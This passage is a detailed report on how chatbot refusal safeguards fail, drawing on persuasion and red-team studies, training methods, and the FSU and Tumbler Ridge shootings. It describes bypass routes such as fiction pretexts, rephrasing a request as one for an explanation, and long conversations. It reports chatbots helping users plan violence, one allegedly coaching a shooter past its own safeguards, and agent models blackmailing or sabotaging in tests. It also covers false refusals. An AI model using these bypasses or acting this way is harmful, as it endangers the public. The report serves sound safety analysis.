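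The technique made some models more compliant and others less. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% of the time after refusing the larger request. Three other Anthropic models also became more compliant, by 14 to 26 percentage points. But compliance fell by 16 points on Claude Haiku 4.5, by 15.5 on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and by 23 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The technique made no clear difference on GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3 Flash.

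Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered direct requests at similar rates, so a user could not have guessed from their ordinary behaviour that the same persuasion tactic would have opposite effects on them. The models did not seem to notice the tactics, since none of the 5,400 replies mentioned one.

Jordan also tested starting with a harmless factual question on the same subject, which the model answered. This lowered compliance with the later request on all nine models, by about 18 points on average. That seems to conflict with the Wharton result for commitment, where an earlier answer was the most effective preparation. The difference is probably that the Wharton prompts began with a milder request of the same kind as the real one, so the model had already given a set of instructions, whereas answering a harmless factual question doesn't set that precedent.

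Harsh opinions about airlines and funeral directors have little to do with lethal harm, so Jordan also used requests from the public test sets, choosing for each model the ones it sometimes refused. Most were for something a person could use, such as instructions, code or a message to send. No model became significantly more compliant on these. Opus 5, which had moved furthest on the opinions, became 13 points less compliant, though with only 30 requests that could be chance.

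Asking for something else did remove the refusals. When Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for usable material as requests for an explanation of the same topic, the models answered 263 of them every time. Calling this a jailbreak would be a stretch, because the user gets an explanation but not the material they originally asked for. An explanation would be enough for some purposes, especially for someone who already has the practical skills.

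In Jordan's figures, the technique's effect on most of the models varied much more between questions than chance alone would produce, so repeating a question adds less information than writing a new one. The Wharton team held 126,000 conversations but used only one pair of prompts for each principle, adapted to six substances. Its estimates are therefore precise for those wordings but only a rough guide to others. The team tested only English, and it warns against treating its table as a general ranking of the principles.

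### When nobody had to persuade the chatbot

In the Wharton and door-in-the-face experiments, the user tries to influence the model's response. Researchers mostly did the reverse in *Killer Apps*, a test that CCDH and CNN published in March 2026. According to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*, they posed as users openly interested in committing violence, then asked questions that would help with an attack.

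The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys to open accounts on ten services in November and December 2025. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* lists the services as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. The researchers used 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and the bombing of synagogues. Desmarais (2026) counts nine, because the researchers ran each one for users in two places. They collected 720 replies, or 72 per chatbot if divided evenly.

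The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports that, on average, the chatbots gave help in three-quarters of cases and discouraged the user in 12%. The chatbots differed widely. Security Management reports that Perplexity helped in every test and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude and My AI were the only two that refused more than half the time. Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its replies. If each chatbot counts equally towards the 12% average, the other nine discouraged the user only about 5% of the time on average.

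OpenAI said the study was flawed. Gizmodo described the findings as "eyebrow-raising" but limited in scope and statistical rigour. Each chatbot gave only 72 replies, drawn from a handful of situations, so a difference of a few points between two products means nothing. But chance can't plausibly explain why one product helped every time and another refused most of the time.

A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as help. The slides on Better Internet for Kids list advice on which weapons do the most harm, but also places to buy weapons and maps of schools and political offices. Any map service will show where a school is. Such a question was alarming because of the conversation before it, so the test measured whether a chatbot took account of that conversation. It would have measured this better if the researchers had also asked each chatbot the same questions without any hint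 of violence. The published accounts mention no such comparison, so it is unclear whether the hints made the weaker products any more cautious.

Even so, the test weakens the version of the misuse defence in which a company says a user tricked its product. That claim is hard to make if the product gives much the same help to a user who openly wants to hurt people. It is more convincing for a product that usually refuses, because the user has to do something to get past the refusal. ChatGPT was one of the eight products that helped more often than not.

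DeepSeek often didn't refuse in the researchers' test. It gave one tester advice on long-range rifles and ended with "Happy (and safe) shooting!". The test took place within weeks of the killing of Angela Shellis, so Roberts may well have met a refusal that DeepSeek didn't give consistently. In that case, a second plain request might have worked as well as the story about the book. The test doesn't settle the matter, since the researchers asked different questions and their averages cover many kinds of help. But it suggests the opposite of Jordan's finding that most refusals are settled, and it examined the service Roberts used at nearly the same time.

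Other testers have found similar gaps between products when the user does apply pressure. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), a research centre at McGill University in Montreal, made 420 attempts to get harmful content from consumer chatbots over several turns, and 145 (35%) fully succeeded. That average also combines products that nearly always refused with others that did far worse. The 35% figure resembles the Wharton control figure only by coincidence, since the two studies used different requests, methods and definitions of success.

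### Tests from late 2026

Companies have changed their products since the CCDH and CNN test. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a separate version of ChatGPT for people aged 13 to 17, with stronger protections around suicide and self-harm, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026). In October Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews technology for families, tested it, found failures in five areas and called it an unacceptable risk, according to Bonifacic's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (2026).

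CCDH published another test of ChatGPT in November 2026, this time on self-harm and related subjects. Its researchers posed as children and judged 41% of the replies harmful. When they used what CCDH calls simple bypass techniques, the share rose to 82%, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). In one conversation ChatGPT wrote a farewell letter for a simulated 13-year-old. CCDH also said ChatGPT almost never alerted the parents, although OpenAI had promised to notify them when a child seemed to be in crisis.

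This is the most direct evidence that persuasion still makes a large difference with a late-2026 product, and its subject is much closer to the deaths in the lawsuits than drug synthesis is. It comes from a campaign group that is helping the state of Oregon with its case against OpenAI, and Newsroom America's summary of the group's announcement gives neither the number of replies nor the techniques. The doubling is large enough that moderate grading errors wouldn't eliminate it. The exact percentages are less reliable because they depend heavily on which questions the researchers ask and what they call harmful.

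A ten-point difference between two of CCDH's tests is too small to show whether ChatGPT is getting safer. CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* reports that 53% of 1,200 ChatGPT replies were judged harmful in 2025. Compared with that figure, the November result of 41% would be an improvement. But CCDH's slides on Better Internet for Kids give 43% for the same generation of model and 53% for its successor, GPT-5. On those figures, the newer model was worse than the older one, and the November result is hardly better than the older model's.

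Tests of attack planning on the newest models are harder to find. *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) describes how the Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 mosque shootings in New Zealand, tested 11 chatbots for a related risk. The foundation examined whether chatbots might radicalise a user who comes to them with a grievance, so its tests do not show how easily such a user could persuade a chatbot to help.

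The November figures bear on OpenAI's claim that Adam Raine disguised his intentions to get past warnings. If 41% of replies were harmful without a bypass and 82% with one, then about half of the harmful replies in the second group would probably have come anyway. Lying to that version of ChatGPT doubled a user's chance of getting a harmful reply, but a truthful user would still have received many. Raine used an older model, and the version that CCDH tested in 2025 was closer to his. The slides on Better Internet for Kids report that a false statement of purpose easily got past that version's safety filters too.

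## How refusal training works and why it gives way

Developers train a model until a refusal becomes the most probable reply to certain requests. No code in the model forbids a particular answer, so anything that shifts the probabilities can weaken the refusal, including a change of wording or a very long conversation. Developers also use other programs and people to catch some of what gets through.

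### How a model learns to refuse

The model first learns to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of human writing, and it picks up facts, styles and habits of conversation. Some of the facts are dangerous, and at this stage the model has no particular tendency to withhold them. If the input looks like a page from a chemistry handbook, the most probable continuation is more of the handbook.

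The model also learns from its training texts how people treat each other. People in these texts often defer to experts, as Meincke and colleagues point out, so a model that predicts the texts well will have learned that experts who ask a question often get an answer.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect example conversations in which an assistant replies as they would like, and train the model to predict those replies. Some of the replies are refusals. No collection can include every dangerous request, so the model has to generalise from the examples in its training data.

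In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies. A separate program called a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The reward model has usually learned from people who compared pairs of replies and picked the better one. Refusals should score well when the request is dangerous and badly when it is harmless, so the model learns which requests to refuse. But people usually prefer the reply that helps them.

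OpenAI added another step, which it calls deliberative alignment, for its reasoning models o1 and o3. Developers attach the written safety policy to a request and instruct a reasoning model to consult it, and the model writes out its reasoning and an answer. Another model, which also has the policy, filters out the unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains on the remaining examples with the policy removed from the request, so that the new model learns to recall the relevant rules without seeing them. In one published example, a user sent o1 a disguised request along with instructions meant to make it comply. In its written reasoning, o1 identified the trick and went through the policy, and it then refused.

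Persuasion raised compliance in the Wharton experiment even though all three models had reasoning switched on. Meincke and colleagues infer that the weakness comes from patterns a model learned in training rather than from its step-by-step reasoning. That is plausible, but they didn't run the same models with reasoning switched off, so it is unclear how much reasoning helped.

### OpenAI's change of approach in 2025

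OpenAI researchers found that training a model either to comply or to refuse had made it sensitive to small changes in phrasing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two versions of a question about fireworks that asked for the same technical information, though one sounded slightly more suspicious. The o3 model refused the more suspicious version and answered the other in full.

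Their alternative, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, directs the training at the reply instead of the request. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers something safer. During reinforcement learning, one reward model scores how well a reply keeps to the safety policy, $s$, and another scores how helpful it is, $h$. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

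$$r = h \times s.$$

In an invented example, a complete but dangerous answer might have $h = 1$ and $s = 0$, so its reward is 0. A curt refusal is perfectly safe but nearly useless, so with $s = 1$ and $h = 0.1$ its reward is 0.1. A safe general explanation with $s = 1$ and $h = 0.6$ has a reward of 0.6, so training favours it.

The formula can favor a reply that contains a small violation. A reply with $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0.7$ would earn 0.63, slightly more than the safe explanation. In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues found that the new method made a model slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about wrongdoing, and they think the extra failures were mostly minor. A reward that tolerates small violations would produce that pattern, though other causes are possible.

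OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing so that the test is whether a reply would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Previously, a model refused if the request sought or closely resembled advice on committing a crime. Now it can give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not detailed guidance. If the user clearly states an intention to cause harm, the model should decline to give even general information.

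Users gain less from a pretext under this policy, because it rules out detailed help with a crime whatever they claim. But a user who hides an intention to kill can still get general information that a user who admits it can't. Tristan Roberts's question to DeepSeek about which of two weapons was better may well be a request for that kind of information, because the answer needs no technical detail.

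To test the method, Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT users and generated four replies to each. They trained two versions of one model that differed only in the safety method. The new method made replies to ambiguous requests safer and left safety about the same elsewhere. Safe replies to malicious requests were also more helpful, by over a point on a four-point scale, because the model offered warnings and alternatives where the older version just declined. Among released models, GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones. The two models differed in many other ways, so the new method probably accounts for only part of the improvement.

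OpenAI's models graded those tests using OpenAI's policy. The company also hired outside reviewers, who judged 2,000 of the prompts without seeing the policy. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the new replies safe, compared with 87% of the old ones. They found the new reply more helpful in 53% of pairs and the old one more helpful in 30%. The reviewers therefore saw a large gain in helpfulness and a small one in safety, although the share of replies they considered clearly unsafe fell by a third.

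Yuan and colleagues break down their results by four subjects: wrongdoing, erotic content, hate and sensitive information. Suicide isn't one of them, so the study is only indirect evidence about how GPT-5 would have treated someone like Adam Raine.

### Checks outside the model

Companies also use safeguards outside the model. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes classifiers that automatically block replies that go against the model's safety training, with stronger protection for minors and for people who haven't logged in. OpenAI admitted that some replies that should have been blocked got through, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious the content was.

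A company can lower the threshold at which a classifier acts, but the classifier will then flag more harmless messages. In a footnote, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a classifier correctly flags 95% of these messages and wrongly flags 1% of all others (both rates are invented). Out of a million messages, 500 would contain such signs. The classifier would flag 475 of them and 9,995 other messages, so only about one flag in 22 would be correct.

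Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. Showing a helpline number to 21 people who don't need it does little harm, but banning 21 innocent users would be a serious mistake. A company can therefore act on weak evidence when the action is mild and demand much stronger evidence before it suspends an account.

When OpenAI's systems detect a user who seems to be planning to hurt others, they send the conversation to a small team of human reviewers who can ban the account and, if the threat looks imminent, may tell the police. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages.

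Even a fast reviewer usually sees a conversation after the user has read the reply. A banned user can open another account, as Roberts did repeatedly on Discord. Flagging a message protects people only if it leads to action. The Raine family's lawyers allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of Adam's messages and that the conversations continued.

### Why refusals weaken

Developers could make a model refuse far more reliably if it didn't also have to be useful. They reward helpfulness because people want help, but Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that emphasizing it too much can let unsafe detail through, while too much emphasis on harmlessness produces false refusals. A persuasive user makes a dangerous request look more like the many requests the model was rewarded for answering in training. The model cannot check the user's story, so it can only respond to how the request looks.

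Research on the inside of models suggests another reason refusals give way. A model turns its input into lists of numbers as it computes a reply, and researchers can look for patterns in those numbers that accompany particular behaviour. Jordan summarises studies which found that refusal depends largely on one such pattern, while a separate pattern tracks whether the request is harmful. If that is right, a model can detect that a request is harmful and still answer it because the refusal pattern is too weak. Other researchers changed whether models refused by rephrasing requests without changing their content, which fits what happened with o3 and the fireworks.

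OpenAI said in August 2025 that safety training can degrade in long conversations. In its example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

One likely cause is that developers have trained refusals mostly on short exchanges. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models behaved badly in a different setting, tests where they acted as agents. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary chats without tools. The researchers concluded that where this training had gaps, the models fell back on patterns from the human text they had first learned from. A months-long conversation may be a similar gap, though the researchers didn't test that.

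The conversation itself can also push the model towards complying. The model's own earlier replies are part of its input, so a long run of warm and agreeable answers makes another one more likely. Jordan cites research in which putting hundreds of examples of compliance in the input made models more likely to comply. An early refusal makes later compliance less likely.

More messages also mean more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose a model responded safely to 99.9% of risky messages and each failure were independent. Someone who sent 300 of them would have a 26% chance of getting at least one unsafe reply. This example is hypothetical, but the lawyers say Raine was sending more than 300 messages a day by the end, so a failure rate that looks negligible for most users could matter a great deal for the heaviest ones.

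OpenAI has since reported progress. In October 2025 it estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen as likely to cause failures. On a separate set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader judged that 91% of the new model's responses met the company's standards, up from 77%. The standards are somewhat uncertain, because clinicians who judged the same mental health responses agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

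A user can also get round a refusal by starting a new conversation, where the model doesn't have access to the earlier warning signs. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a remedy in which a separate model writes short factual notes about serious warning signs, and ChatGPT can use them for a limited time in later conversations. The company also trained ChatGPT to reinterpret an innocent-looking request in light of what came before.

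In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations, the default model improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The company gave no starting rates, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. CCDH's test of ChatGPT six months later suggests many failures remained.

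### How much suspicion justifies a refusal

Even if a model could take account of everything a user had ever typed, its designers would still have to decide how suspicious it should be. Suppose that one in 10,000 people who ask a certain question means harm. Half of the people who mean harm say they are writing fiction, and so do a fifth of the harmless people. All of these numbers are invented. Out of 20,000 people who ask, the groups look like this:

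| | Mean harm | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Say it is for fiction | 1 | about 4,000 |
| Do not say so | 1 | about 16,000 |

People who mean harm mention fiction two and a half times as often as harmless people do, so mentioning it raises the odds that a person means harm from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 4,000. But a model that refuses everyone who mentions fiction will still turn away about 4,000 harmless people for each harmful one.

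Whether that is worth it depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let $p$ be the chance that the person means harm, $B$ the benefit lost by a false refusal and $H$ the harm prevented by a correct one. On average a refusal prevents $pH$ of harm and costs $(1-p)B$ of benefit, so the model should refuse when

$$pH > (1-p)B, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > \frac{B}{B+H}.$$

With $p$ at 1 in 4,000, refusing makes sense if $H$ is more than about 4,000 times $B$. $H$ includes only the harm that the refusal would prevent, which is very little if the person would find the answer elsewhere or get it on the next try. A question connected with murder can therefore fail this test, even though a death is vastly worse than a novelist's annoyance.

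A crude calculation shows why it matters how often refusals prevent killings. Suppose the victim would otherwise live 40 more years, and refusing a would-be killer prevents the killing one time in 100. The refusal is then worthwhile if each harmless person loses less than about 53 minutes to it. If it prevents the killing one time in a million, the limit is about a third of a second. A designer who doesn't know which probability is closer to the truth can't say whether the model should refuse, and more careful training won't answer that question.

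The rule also implies that, in the example, the model should refuse people who mention fiction and answer people who don't if $H$ is between 4,000 and 16,000 times $B$. Once people who mean harm learn this, they will stop mentioning fiction, and most of the people the model refuses will be novelists. A claim that anybody can make or leave out at will is therefore a poor basis for deciding whom to help.

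OpenAI's newer method improves the trade by offering something between an answer and a refusal. Suppose that leaving out the operational detail costs a harmless person only a twentieth of $B$ but still prevents nine-tenths of $H$. Putting those quantities into the rule, a partial answer beats a full one when

$$p > \frac{0.05B}{0.05B + 0.9H}.$$

If $H$ is much larger than $B$, the new threshold is about one-eighteenth of the old one, so the model can be cautious with many more people. Most novelists don't need exact quantities. The method helps less when the dangerous part of an answer is also the part that harmless people want.

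The calculation is different for someone who may be suicidal. Cutting that person off could increase the danger, so $B$ may be very large. But $p$ may also be large. After weeks of messages about wanting to die, the chance that a question about methods is serious is far higher than 1 in 10,000, and a claim that the question is for fiction should hardly lower it. The best response is probably to withhold the method and keep talking. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to respond in roughly this way, by refusing to give instructions for self-harm, moving to a safer response and showing local crisis services.

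### How often models refuse harmless requests

Researchers measure false refusals with prompts that look dangerous but aren't. In August 2026, Jordan tested six models on 5,914 of these prompts, along with 1,149 controversial prompts and 601 harmful ones. The models now answer nearly all the harmless prompts in older test sets.

If the harmful prompts are left out, Jordan's counts imply that the models refused about 11% of the time. That figure includes the controversial prompts, which probably drew more than their share of the refusals. Even if all of those refusals had been to harmless prompts, the models would have refused under 13% of the harmless prompts. These figures exclude requests that a company's own classifier blocked, which Jordan counted separately.

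The rate for ordinary users must be far lower, since few people ask questions designed to look alarming. But the older test sets have been public for years, and developers may have trained models on them or on similar questions. A model that answers all the familiar trick questions could still refuse an unusual question from a nurse.

False refusals also seem to depend heavily on the kind of help a person asks for, since Jordan's models usually explained a topic even after refusing to provide something usable. Asking for an explanation instead will probably work for a student who only wants to understand a subject, but it won't help a security engineer who needs working code.

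OpenAI checked for a related side effect when it introduced its notes on earlier warning signs. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with the notes and responses without them. This is reassuring for most people. But evaluators rated the notes 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors, and an average over everyday chats could easily hide harm to the few people whom the notes describe wrongly.

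### Teaching reasons, and removing knowledge

Some researchers think refusals and other safe behaviour would hold up better if models learned the reasons for them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude explains which values the company wants the model to have and why. Anthropic treats it as the final authority over other training. Kutasov and colleagues tested how well training based on reasons works.

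Researchers tested Claude in fictional scenarios where, acting as an agent, it had an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, took such opportunities 22% of the time. They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant had a similar opportunity and didn't take it, but this only reduced the rate to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

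A much smaller set of examples did equally well, even though it looked quite unlike the test. In those conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. Before training, the researchers had Claude rewrite each reply to fit the constitution more closely. When they skipped that step, the rate of misconduct rose to 19%.

They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment this reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Training directly on scenarios like the test improved the test score but barely improved behaviour in separate audits, so a developer who trains that way might wrongly believe a problem has gone.

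All of these tests concern misconduct by the model itself. Kutasov and colleagues didn't measure whether learning reasons makes a model harder to talk into helping a user who means harm. It might, because a model that has learned why a detail is dangerous may depend less on whether the request sounds suspicious. But a persuasive user also supplies reasons, and a model that weighs reasons might be more easily swayed by a convincing false one.

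*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the explanations a model learns from can also affect what it takes from later training. The researchers trained models on documents about the models' written rules before the usual safety training. Two models given identical safety training could end up with different values, depending on the documents.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods for ten known problems, including compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods significantly reduced all ten and also worked on larger models. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Progress on known jailbreaks may therefore become quick and cheap. However, the agents relied on public tests to see whether a method worked,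 and those tests don't cover new approaches that users may try.

In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, the broader effort to make models behave as intended, "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey added that attempts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the results from May, when Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious kind of training carried over badly, but it suggests that the better methods haven't solved the problem.

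Lindsey also worries that the newest models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. That would make OpenAI's deliberative approach harder to check, because developers would have less evidence of whether a model had applied the safety policy. Anthropic now monitors the model's internal activity directly, but the team doesn't yet consider these monitors reliable enough to be the main defence.

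A more drastic option is for developers to try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that no pretext can bring it out, by removing texts on a dangerous subject from the training data. The model may still have some dangerous abilities, because one that is good at programming can probably work out some ways to attack software without having read about them.

Even a partial reduction in a model's dangerous knowledge may be worthwhile when a company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the company's classifiers and train it to stop refusing, but restoring missing knowledge takes more work.

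Removing dangerous texts from the training data is most promising for specialised subjects such as growing pathogens, where a developer can identify the texts and most users would never miss them. It would do little about the kinds of requests involved in most deaths linked to chatbots, because medical books, news reports and crime novels describe how people die. A model trained without them would be much less useful to everyone else.

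## What an answer adds to a person's ability to do harm

A refusal protects people only if it withholds something the user couldn't get without the chatbot. To judge whether a refusal would have helped in a particular attack, we need to know what the attacker wanted from the chatbot, what it gave them, whether they could have got the same thing elsewhere, and whether they would have attacked anyway.

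A chatbot's answer can be a but-for cause of one victim's death even if the attack would have happened without it. Without help, a determined attacker might have picked a less deadly time or failed to get a weapon working, and so killed fewer people.

### Florida State University

In April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six others at Florida State University in Tallahassee. The accused man, Phoenix Ikner, was a student there. WCTV, a local television station, later obtained his ChatGPT conversations from the state attorney's office.

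According to ClickOrlando (2026), Ikner asked about notable terrorists in America and whether the Virginia Tech and Columbine killers counted as terrorists. In April he asked how the country would react to a shooting at FSU, and how many victims it usually takes to get media coverage. He suggested a number, and ChatGPT replied that a shooting of that size at the university would almost certainly make the national news. He then asked about shotguns and handguns. WLRN (2026) reported that he also asked, hours before the attack, whether Florida has a maximum-security prison and whether courts convict most school shooters.

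Within two hours, according to Orlando Weekly, ChatGPT explained how to fire two guns and told him when the student union was busiest. It also asked what he planned to use a weapon for, so that it could recommend a suitable one. At 11:54, three minutes before the first shot, he sent his last request, which was about operating a shotgun. ChatGPT answered and offered to adapt its answer if his shotgun was a different model.

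OpenAI spokesperson Kate Waters said that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime" and had not encouraged or promoted anything harmful, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. She said that after learning of the shooting, the company found an account it believed was the suspect's and gave it to the police. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, describes the suspect's conversations with ChatGPT as advice on which gun to use, what ammunition went with it and when to go to campus, according to Michigan Public. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a fact works as advice for someone deciding what to do.

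The chatbot's last reply is the best-known part of the case because it came three minutes before the first shot, but it may have contributed nothing to the deaths. The reply was about a shotgun, and an Associated Press report carried by PBS describes the gunman firing a handgun. Unless he also used the shotgun, or tried to, the reply had no effect on who died. If he did use it, the argument that he could have found the information elsewhere is less convincing than usual. Anyone can find instructions for a common gun in its manual or in a video, but a man with three minutes left might not have looked.

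The answer about the student union probably added even less. Ikner studied at the university, and the building has food and shops, so he very likely knew already that it fills up around lunchtime.

There is also little sign that a refusal would have stopped him. Somebody who asks how to operate a gun minutes before opening fire has already made most of his decisions. The reply about media coverage, though, could have influenced how many people he set out to shoot. But anyone who follows the news would guess the information in it, so any influence it had was on his motives and not on his abilities.

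A better criticism of ChatGPT concerns the questions as a whole. A journalism student might ask how the media cover shootings, and a hunter might ask about shotguns, but very few people ask about victims, a named university, guns and crowds all in the same period. Even if each answer added almost nothing to what Ikner could do, the questions together were a warning sign, and OpenAI found the account only after the shooting.

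### The same defence in Las Vegas

In January 2025, a suicidal military veteran blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas after using ChatGPT for feedback on explosives and on evading surveillance. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him information "already publicly available on the internet" and had warned him against harmful or illegal activity, Mother Jones reported.

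The argument that the information was already public is weaker for explosives than for the opening hours of a student union. Someone who asks for feedback on a plan wants to know whether it will work, and he can't learn that from a public document unless he already knows how to apply it. Whether ChatGPT's feedback improved his plan depends on the particular replies, and the company's statement doesn't address that question.

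### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teacher at the local secondary school, wounded about two dozen other people and killed herself.

Eight months earlier, in June 2025, she had described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, and an automated system flagged them to OpenAI, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Some of the employees who debated the case thought her writing might be a sign of real violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to tell the Canadian police. The leaders decided against it, and the company banned her account without telling anyone outside.

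Van Rootselaar opened a second account. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company has a system for detecting banned users who return. The system missed her, and OpenAI found the second account only after her name became public.

For months, outsiders knew almost nothing about what ChatGPT had written to the Tumbler Ridge shooter. In September 2026, *Mother Jones* published what it said were extracts from the conversations, but did not disclose its sources. According to the article, as summarised in The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026), ChatGPT suggested that she could get past its safeguards by presenting violent requests as fictional or hypothetical, and when she did, it gave her information about what a weapon would do.

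If the extracts are genuine, Van Rootselaar got her pretext from the chatbot, so she was hardly a persuasive user like Tristan Roberts, who thought up his own story about a book. It is awkward for a company to blame users for misleading its product when the product's own answers describe how to do it. The suggestion may not have worked, though, because a model generates text about its safeguards the same way it generates any other text, and that text can be wrong.

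In December, a California judge ordered the release of the conversations, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), and lawyers for victims and their families filed new documents that quote from them. The claims in these documents are still one side's allegations, but others can now check the quotations they rest on.

According to NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026), the lawyers allege that Van Rootselaar asked ChatGPT more than 100 questions about explosives and modifying her guns between June 2025 and February 2026, and that it treated them as routine. They say it congratulated her on getting round the ban, told her how to avoid attention and gave her advice on timing less than three hours before she attacked the school. They also quote it telling her that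 an attack would make her famous. CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026) adds that she allegedly played out the school attack dozens of times in these conversations, and that ChatGPT helped her make a weapon part.

OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting and describing the conversations selectively, which leaves open whether the quotations are accurate. The company also says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to a TechCrunch article summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

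Both sides' figures could be right. A model that refuses 1,800 requests can still answer 100 dangerous ones, and a person who needs a particular fact only has to get it once. The refusals show that the safeguards often worked, but OpenAI's product had refused her 1,800 times, and even a simple counter could have flagged her as a problem user.

According to OpenAI, Van Rootselaar wrote that she didn't like ChatGPT's newer updates after it gave her a series of safe completions, which leave out dangerous specifics instead of refusing outright. If that summary is accurate, the method, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, withheld something that a dangerous user wanted. Her complaint doesn't show whether she then got it some other way.

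She had other sources. The Wall Street Journal found that she had posted pictures of herself at a gun range, claimed to have made a cartridge with a 3D printer and discussed gun enthusiasts' videos online. She had also built a video game that simulated a mass shooting. A person with those interests would have learned little about ordinary firearms from a chatbot.

Some of the alleged help went further. A beginner who makes or modifies a weapon part may struggle to work out what went wrong, and a chatbot that answers follow-up questions could determine whether the part works. But this help affected the deaths only if she made the part and used it. The answers about explosives probably had no effect on the deaths, because she killed her victims with guns.

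Van Rootselaar could probably have carried out a shooting without ChatGPT. It is harder to judge whether she would have wanted to than it is in Roberts's case, where the chatbot's only known contribution was a single comparison of weapons. In Van Rootselaar's case, the lawyers describe eight months of conversation, much of it about violence, with praise and promises of fame.

### The decision not to call the police

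OpenAI did not call the police in June 2025, and this is a separate possible cause of the deaths. Whether it was a cause depends on what would have happened if OpenAI had called.

OpenAI's rule for contacting the police required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after employees debated her account, so the attack was not imminent at the time in the ordinary sense of the word. The leaders may have applied the rule correctly and still made a disastrous decision, because a rule that requires imminence will miss people who plan slowly. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, so it can refer a case even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, it would have told the police about the account.

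The lawyers, by contrast, allege that OpenAI's investigators concluded that Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, and that executives responsible for the company's public image overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, took part in the decision, and denied that public relations had anything to do with it (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Which account is true matters a great deal to how much blame the company deserves, but it doesn't change what a call to the police would have achieved, because they would have received the same information either way.

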